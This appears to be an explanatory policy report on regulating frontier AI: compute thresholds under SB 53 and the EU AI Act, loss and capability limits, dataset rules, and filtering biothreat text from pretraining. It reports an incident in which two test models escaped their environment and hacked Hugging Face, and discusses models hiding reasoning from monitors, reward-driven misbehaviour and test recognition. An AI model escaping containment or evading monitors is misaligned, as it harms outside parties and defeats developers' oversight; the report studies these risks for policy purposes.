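| Pretraining and post-training (Epoch AI) | 10 | 1,000 | 10²³ |

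By Patel and Han's figures, better datasets alone would bring the needed compute well below the threshold. But a threefold gain explains only a modest part of the broader estimates. The rest could come from model designs, post-training, or synthetic and commissioned text, which Patel and Han did not test. Epoch AI suspects that data explains most of the total.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's range of twofold to 50-fold a year, for example, compounds to anything from 8-fold to 125,000-fold over three years. There is much stronger evidence that a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ corresponds to more ability each year than there is for how much more. Data is one of several reasons for the increase.

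The compute a model uses to answer queries widens the gap further. The Center for Data Innovation notes that reasoning models do much of their computation after training, when they respond to queries, and the thresholds don't count it. The *s1* model solved two more competition problems when it had to reason for longer, with no change in its training compute. This is an easier problem for regulators than data quality, because a developer can count the operations in an answer just as it counts those in a training run. However, the developer or a user can change the amount of compute per answer at any time after the model is classified.

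### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also argues that California left a gap in its oversight by relying on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone. The example is a July 2026 incident in which two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's finding that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said instead that the incident was not covered because it did not meet the law's standard for reporting.

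The compute threshold settles whether a model is a frontier model at all. The reporting standard settles which events involving a frontier model its developer has to report. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and its definition has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
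- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage does not meet the first three parts, however much compute the model used. Only the last part might apply, and it requires both deception of the developer and evidence of a higher catastrophic risk. The law's wording therefore supports the state's explanation. The compute threshold could also have excluded the incident if both models were below it, but a threshold of 10²⁵ would not by itself have made such a break-in reportable. The incident is therefore weak evidence about compute thresholds and even weaker evidence about data.

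The proposals that followed mostly fit this reading. OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to a federal bill. In November, the Governor of California announced new recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), including wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations also include baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the choice of threshold matter less.

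### Is a rough filter good enough?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds in their current form are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her reasons include that carefully selected text can replace extra compute, and that small recent models often outperform large older ones, as Llama 3 8B did with Falcon 180B from the previous year.

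That comparison is about size, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it trained on only 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times Llama's total. The example therefore still holds for compute, though the gap is smaller. A model's date also matters, because Meta had better data and methods to draw on when it trained Llama 3.

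Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they defend it as the best available initial filter because regulators can use it early, outsiders can verify it, and it correlates with a model's capabilities. They propose that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should help determine which safeguards the model needs.

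The two positions overlap. Hooker recommends compute thresholds that change with the distribution of current models, along with an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other metrics. They disagree with Hooker about how often a filter can be wrong and still be worth having.

A compute threshold's mistakes are harder to notice when it misses a capable model than when it catches a weak one. A model trained on poor text may cross the threshold, but testing will reveal its weakness at the expense of some wasted effort, and in the EU its developer can contest the classification. When a model trained on excellent text stays below the threshold, no test follows, so nobody learns that it was missed. Heim and Koessler's reply that thresholds only trigger scrutiny addresses the wasted effort but not the missed models.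 The Commission's power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP partly remedies this, but only if officials have some other reason to look. SB 53 has no equivalent.

A defender of thresholds could also argue that good data practices spread. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu are public, and any developer can copy their filters. If every developer had equally good text, data quality would no longer cause the ranking of models by compute to differ from their ranking by ability.

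If better data improved all developers' models equally, compute would still rank the models correctly, but the threshold would be out of date. A legislature could fix that by lowering the threshold, but this wouldn't correct for differences between developers. Suppose one developer's text is so much better that its models need only a third of the compute to match a rival's. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then miss some of that developer's capable models, while a threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁵ would cover weaker models from the rival, so no single threshold would treat the two alike. Such differences are likely to last, because leading developers keep their methods private, and text that a company commissions or generates for itself doesn't spread the way a published filter does.

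### Lowering the threshold

Both the EU and California have procedures for revising their definitions. The Commission can itself amend the EU threshold, and the AI Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as grounds for doing so. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which decides whether to adopt them. The first review is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI supports such updates. It defends thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow and proportionate, but warns that numerical ones are especially likely to become obsolete.

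It is unclear whether to raise or lower the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the aim is to cover a handful of exceptional models, growth in compute is a reason to raise the threshold, but growth in efficiency is a reason to lower it. A fixed threshold can cover hundreds of models and still miss some of the best.

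Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish said that the company had supported 10²⁶ in SB 53 as a starting point. The lower threshold would cover the example model with its threefold gain. It would also cover the largest Llama 3 model, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and is far behind the best models of 2026.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that the costs would reach smaller developers with less capable models, and that richer laboratories could absorb them more easily. He said that leading models are trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

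McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison with leading models. A frontier Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The point about cost is stronger. At the speed of the largest DataComp-LM runs, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.6 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $13 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A hobbyist couldn't afford that, but a modest company could, and audits and reports would take up a much larger share of its spending than of Anthropic's. How many such companies would have to pay for them depends on how a law defines a large developer. If California kept its $500 million revenue test, companies below it would face only the lighter duties.

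A threshold adjusted for data quality would in principle avoid some of this trouble by covering efficient models without covering old ones, but California's criteria show why it is impractical. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that a definition applies, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Controlled training runs, the best available test of a dataset, do badly on all three criteria, whereas training compute does fairly well.

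### Covering companies instead of models

Legislators can also write rules for companies, whose revenue or spending is easier to establish than the value of their data. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They see SB 53 partly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, so that evidence will leave out companies the law doesn't cover.

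SB 53 already has a company test, but it applies in addition to the compute threshold. The law doesn't cover a developer with billions in revenue if that developer has never trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Even when the law covers a developer, the developer's models below the threshold don't count as frontier models. A company like Anthropic can therefore be subject to SB 53 even if most of its models from a given year are not frontier models under the law.

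Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending instead of compute as its threshold. According to the Reason Foundation, the bill covers a developer if it spent at least $100 million over the past year and any one model cost it at least $5 million. Spending can account for data better than FLOP does, because expert-written text, large-scale filtering and synthetic data all cost money. If the bill's total includes those costs, a developer that shifts its budget from chips to data stays covered. The threshold would still miss text that a company obtains cheaply, for example by distilling a rival's model.

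A broader proposal is the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative. The California Attorney General's file on it lists several measures of a company's size: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, more than $500 million in yearly research spending or AI revenue, more than 500 AI employees, and training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. The capital and research spending measures would cover a well-funded developer with no sales yet, which a revenue test alone would miss. The initiative adds a separate requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems.

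Company tests are good at finding organisations with the means to build frontier models. They work less well for a small team that starts from someone else's model, as *s1* did with Qwen, because the original developer did most of the spending. They also don't identify which of a large company's models need close examination. A regulator would have to examine them all, leave the choice to the company, or apply another test to the models themselves.

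## Regulating by loss or capability instead of compute

A regulator could avoid having to value a company's data by measuring the trained model instead. If better text improves a model, the model's results should improve too, even when nobody can say which documents made the difference. The results should also reflect improvements from a better design or from training on answers distilled from another model. The regulator could measure the pretrained model's loss, which is its average error in predicting held-out text, or the finished model's scores on capability tests.

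Leading developers used to keep their loss figures secret. Then OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs within two weeks in late 2026, as part of an argument about how to slow AI development.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss to compare models and to set shared safety standards. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki regards training better compressors as the main source of AI's intelligence, and most other techniques as ways of using that intelligence.

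*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's scale reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The limits would be an industry standard, though a legislature could write the same measure into law.

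Loss has some practical advantages for this purpose. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, Pachocki favors loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests, and can give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

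OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November 2026) and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Perplexity fell from 2.47 for GPT-4o to 2.08 for the unreleased model.

### How fast loss is falling

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). In the fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the older rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70.

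The factor of seven is uncertain. The second line covers less than a year, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two indexes of test performance, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching acceleration. On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length. Progress of that kind raises test scores while barely changing the loss.

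The acceleration may have a more ordinary explanation. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. The data fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. METR also found that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, but the change was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years. The factor of seven therefore probably reflects a stalled period at OpenAI as well as a fast one, and would be a poor guide to the whole industry.

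### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now produces much of a model's ability.

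Kaplan's evidence combines OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method to put results from many tests on one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The index scores come from a competitor, but Epoch AI publishes similar ones, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities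 but not an upper bound".

Loss is more informative when models have had similar post-training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both from before or outside OpenAI's line of reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. The figures that 机器之心 gives for Anthropic's newest models also mostly move together:

| Anthropic model (2026) | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
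|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the August model is out of order. Kaplan therefore considers loss a much better guide to ability than training compute, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run.

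*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model after pretraining only). At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. If the result applied to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would apply neatly. A cap would also give companies a reason to work harder on everything except pretraining.

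Kaplan also raises that shift as an objection. Companies might take smaller pretrained models and apply much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores at the expense of its instructions. Anthropic audited four models from the same round of post-training for misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that better pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Results from four models at one company aren't enough to establish which danger is greater.

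The remaining objection is that a limit would give developers, who normally want a low loss, a reason to inflate the measured loss. Kaplan argues that a developer could do this without weakening the finished model, and would lose almost nothing by it, because customers never use the pretrained model directly. A developer might also change its training method for good reasons and raise its measured loss as a side effect, so an inspector could find it hard to tell evasion from ordinary research.

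### Whose text?

A limit on loss must also specify the text on which loss is measured. OpenAI and Anthropic use different text and different units, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, less than half the loss of OpenAI's strongest unreleased model. If OpenAI's 0.70 were applied to Anthropic's figures, Anthropic would appear to have passed it years ago.

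Part of the difference comes from tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the average loss is 0.90 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. Dividing by the number of bytes instead, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for Chinchilla, removes this distortion, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy. The same problem can arise when one company changes tokenizers, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the one the company adopted with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary generally means fewer and longer tokens, each harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could make the loss curve before 2026 look flatter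 than it was.

Differences in the test text are harder to correct for. Chinchilla's loss was three times as high on chat logs as on code, and no formula converts one into the other for a model nobody has tested on both. A third party could give every developer the same text, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be fairly easy. But whatever text it chose would favour some training data over others. OpenAI's held-out set, which it admits is small, consists of code. Critics have noted that developers now emphasise code more in training, which could lower the loss on code without a matching rise in general ability.

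Ivanov's study measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice among the three hardly changed the main result, though single datasets within each collection agreed less well. A broad mixture of new text would therefore be a reasonable basis for comparing general-purpose models.

But those developers had no limit to avoid. A developer subject to one could leave out training text that resembles the held-out text, or give it less weight. Even without any such intention, a model's loss on a particular text can worsen as its ability improves. The stricter filters that Nait Saada and colleagues tested improved science scores but often worsened predictions of the trusted text. A developer that improved its data could therefore move further from a limit based on such a text.

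Keeping the text secret would make it harder for developers to train a model to evade the limit, but they could not then check how close a run was to it. If the text were public, copies would end up in training data and lower the loss of models that had merely memorised them. The third party could replace the text every year, but a loss of 0.70 on the new text would not mean the same as 0.70 on the old. To find the equivalent limit, the third party would have to run older models on each new text, which is feasible as long as developers keep those models available.

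### Capability tests

Tests of the finished model can measure improvements that loss does not. Reinforcement learning, distilled answers and longer reasoning all raise scores, and so does better training text if it improves the tested skills. Customers also care about those skills. Kaplan argues that this makes a low score harder to fake than a high loss, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or deceive the testers. The argument is weaker for a model that a company uses only for its own research, since that model has no customers.

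A threshold based on an index of many tests would depend less on any one of them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic's version combines internal and public tests and can score a model that has taken only some of them. Under the index's formula, if leaked answers raise a model's score on one test from 50 to 90 per cent, the capability implied by that test rises by ln 9, or 2.2, divided by the test's slope s. With ten similar tests and one leak, the overall estimate would rise by roughly a tenth of that. An index gives no such protection if training data targets all the tests at once, as Apple's selection of web pages did with ten standard tests. The choice of tests could then determine whether the model crossed a threshold.

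Contamination and targeted training data usually raise a score, which only wastes some of a regulator's effort. A low score for a capable model is more serious, and it can occur without any dishonesty. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with their public ones, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 176.4 might be higher with better settings. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify how long a model may reason and what tools it may use.

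Tests also cover some abilities much better than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Models do best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR therefore added tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A threshold based mostly on automatically checked tests could classify a model correctly for coding but be a poor measure of whether it can direct research.

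Timing is the main weakness of capability tests as a legal trigger. A developer knows its training compute before it starts, but a full test has to wait for the finished model. By then the company may already be using the model internally, and any risk from training itself has passed without oversight. Forecasting test results before training could help. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple curve as the training budget grows, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. Fitting this curve directly extrapolated better than earlier methods. A developer could submit such a forecast before a large run, but would have to fit the curve to smaller models trained on its own data. A regulator without that data could not repeat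 the calculation.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to keep the early timing of a compute threshold while giving credit for better data and methods. It multiplies training compute by an efficiency factor:

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain over a reference dataset and method

By this count, the 400-billion-parameter example model with its threefold gain would just exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. None of the laws with that threshold counts compute this way. Legislators who wanted to count it this way would need a source for the size of the gain.

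They could use an industry average, which would be available before training. But the yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate is about sixfold on average, and fourfold or twentyfold if they rely on a single family of Llama models. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP three years after the reference date:

| Assumed yearly gain | Gain over three years | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
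| 6 | 216 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 20 | 8,000 | 8.0 × 10²⁷ |

Whether this model exceeds 10²⁶ depends entirely on the assumed rate. Applying an average rate also gives every developer the same credit, so it has the same effect as lowering the ordinary threshold each year and does not account for differences between developers.

A separate gain for each model would capture those differences. The developer could estimate it from controlled training runs, but would face all the problems of choosing a reference dataset, a scale and a set of tests. Or a regulator could test the finished model and estimate how much compute the reference method would have needed for the same score. The result would be a capability score converted into units of compute. It would be available no earlier than the score itself, and it would be less certain because the conversion adds error.

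### Using several measures together

| Measure | When it is available | When better text counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Never | Data, design and compute spent on answers |
| Effective compute, industry average | Before training | Only through the average | Differences between developers |
| Pretraining loss | During and after pretraining | When it helps predict the held-out text | Post-training and compute spent on answers |
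| Capability tests | After training, with rough forecasts earlier | When it improves the tested skills | Untested abilities |
| Effective compute, measured per model | After training | When it improves the tested skills | Untested abilities |

Because these measures fail in different cases, a rule could require scrutiny when a model crosses any one of several thresholds. With a loss limit of 0.88 and an index threshold of 145, such a rule would cover GPT-4.5 and o3 but not GPT-4o or o1. Requiring a model to cross both thresholds would cover none of the four. The broader rule also covers more weak models, which is an acceptable drawback when the consequence is a round of testing but a serious one when it is a halt to development.

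Larsen, Lifland and Westover belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. They assessed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months, and concluded that it would help but less than other ways of slowing down. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Companies would also keep discovering better methods without using them in large runs. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once if the limit ended, so part of the delay might be lost. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because even a temporary delay would provide more time, and because companies could amend a basic standard once they had one. They would prefer to combine it with restrictions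 on pretraining research.

Kaplan also prefers a combination of measures. Loss would remain as an early warning, alongside an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this arrangement.

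Such evaluators would be especially useful for checking loss, since the published loss figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models come only from the companies. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would judge compliance. Larsen and colleagues think the judge should be a third party with competent technical auditors, who would test models for hidden abilities and read the training code and datasets.

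## Rules that address the data itself

Auditors who read a developer's datasets need a standard to judge them by. The EU AI Act is the obvious place to look, because it mentions data quality in its rules for both the most capable models and high-risk uses of AI.

### The token count in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it designates a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. The list has seven criteria, including "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens", according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

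A token count measures only a dataset's size, so it is the same for a trillion tokens of raw web text as for a trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, which was made from that text. Yet by the Apple study's figures, models trained on the raw text needed about 2.6 times as much compute to do equally well on ten standard tests.

The count also adds little to the other criteria. The list includes the number of parameters and the training compute, and C ≈ 6ND links all three. An official who knows that a model has 400 billion parameters and took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train can work out that it trained on 15 trillion tokens. A count of unique tokens would be more informative because it would show how often the developer repeated its text, but the annex doesn't specify one.

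Because of the word "or", the European Commission can consider only size under this criterion. It can also give the criterion little weight, since Recital 111 describes designation as an overall assessment. In its published answers, the Commission lists capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples of the criteria, but not data. Officials who want to designate an unusually efficient model will therefore probably rely on tests of the finished model.

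### Article 10 and high-risk systems

Article 10 describes data quality more fully. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include some used in health care and criminal justice. Their training data must suit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as possible. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and consider the place and setting where the system will operate.

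This test combines freedom from error with fitness for use. A hospital system trained on accurate records of young adults could fail it if the hospital mainly treats the elderly. A developer can check both because the system has a defined purpose. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (Yao, 2026) describes a model that the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center built with the data company Snorkel AI to find patients with HER2-positive cancer. Experts wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The model classified 93 per cent of cases correctly. Each label was either right or wrong, and the developers could have counted the patients by age or sex to check whether the records were representative.

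A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the Act regulates these models separately, according to their capabilities. Article 10's data standards would also be a poor guide to those capabilities. The 1,000 training examples in *s1* greatly improved a model's mathematics, even though almost half the answers were wrong. A flawless set of hospital records could also be far too small to train a capable model.

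Even fairness depends only partly on the dataset. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer who has few examples of a group can compensate by giving those examples more weight, and other training choices can introduce bias even when the dataset is representative.

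Article 10 does not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the article's start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

### Standards for datasets

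The delay is partly due to late technical standards, which are supposed to turn phrases such as "sufficiently representative" into something a company can check. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, and were still working on the rest.

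An international series already exists. ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for analytics and machine learning, and its part on measurement includes characteristics such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. Many of the measures are ratios, for example:

completeness = number of values present / number of values expected

If 950 of 1,000 patient records include an age, completeness for age is 0.95. The standard leaves each organisation to decide which characteristics matter and what scores are acceptable. Web text is harder to score this way because a blog post has no set number of values it should contain. A model could also learn very different things from two datasets with the same scores.

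China treats high-quality datasets as a goal of industrial policy. Yao reports that its National Data Administration issued a plan in 2026 to improve the national supply of data for AI. Officials report progress by the number and size of datasets. In August 2025 the head of the administration, Liu Liehong, said China had built more than 35,000 high-quality datasets totalling more than 400 petabytes. A national classification guide sorts datasets by whether their knowledge is general, common to an industry or specialised within one. These categories help a buyer find medical or industrial data, but they don't measure how much a dataset would improve a model.

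### What developers must disclose

Other rules make developers describe their data and let others judge it. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings. These include the sources, the number of data points, any personal or copyrighted material, any synthetic data, and how the developer cleaned or processed the data. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025.

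Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such summaries describe what is in a dataset but not why the developer included it. OpenAI's Californian statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. It doesn't explain how the company's web crawler chooses pages, or how staff decide whether licensed or labelled data is suitable. Google's description, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, is about as general.

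More detail about sources would still not establish the quality of the data. A developer that keeps half of its web text and one that keeps 2 per cent can both truthfully state that they removed low-quality pages. To learn anything about the effect of filtering, a reader would need to know at least the filter, the cut-off and the share of text that passed. Orr wants developers to explain their reasons for choosing a filter as well. This would help people contest decisions about whose writing to include, but it wouldn't show that the filter worked.

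The EU also requires developers to keep a longer account of their training data, which they don't have to publish. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, this technical documentation must cover how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a description of data quality, but it includes no score that officials could use to compare companies.

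Compliance has been poor. Only four developers had published the EU summary by March 2026, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). This may be partly because the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Developers also have a reason to stay vague, because a detailed list of sources helps copyright holders sue them. Shen and colleagues note that AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to a particular agency, and that the state law likely to apply caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. EU fines for breaking transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

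### Removing dangerous knowledge

Regulators might have more success with a narrower question, such as whether the training data contains detailed information about dangerous pathogens. The best evidence that this matters comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The study tested whether a model pretrained without such text would remain ignorant of the subject even after someone tried to teach it.

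They filtered the data in two steps:

1. A program searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms typical of papers on biological threats. It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90 per cent.
2. A small classifier, trained on papers that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected those it judged to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The strict version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the final stage of training, which used 50 billion tokens richer in science, the word search flagged 9.36 per cent of documents. Adding the classifier there cleared almost half of the flagged documents and reduced the share removed to 4.96 per cent.

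Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens with the same settings. The runs on filtered data repeated a little of it to reach that total. Each run took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, using C ≈ 6ND, so a compute threshold would not distinguish between them. The filter's classifier added 0.83 per cent to the compute.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions. The results come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page that accompanies the released models.

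| Model | Threat-related biology, multiple choice (%) | Threat-related biology, answers rated separately (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Strict filter, with the classifier added in the final stage | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Unfiltered, with safeguards added after training | 27.42 | 24.44 | 42.73 |

Filtering brought one biology score close to the level of random guessing and reduced the other by 8 to 9 points, with little change in general knowledge. The safeguards in the last row, which disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful text, did at least as well on these tests but were much easier to undo. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened them but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. After 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers,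 the filtered models had learned some of the missing material but still scored below the original unfiltered model.

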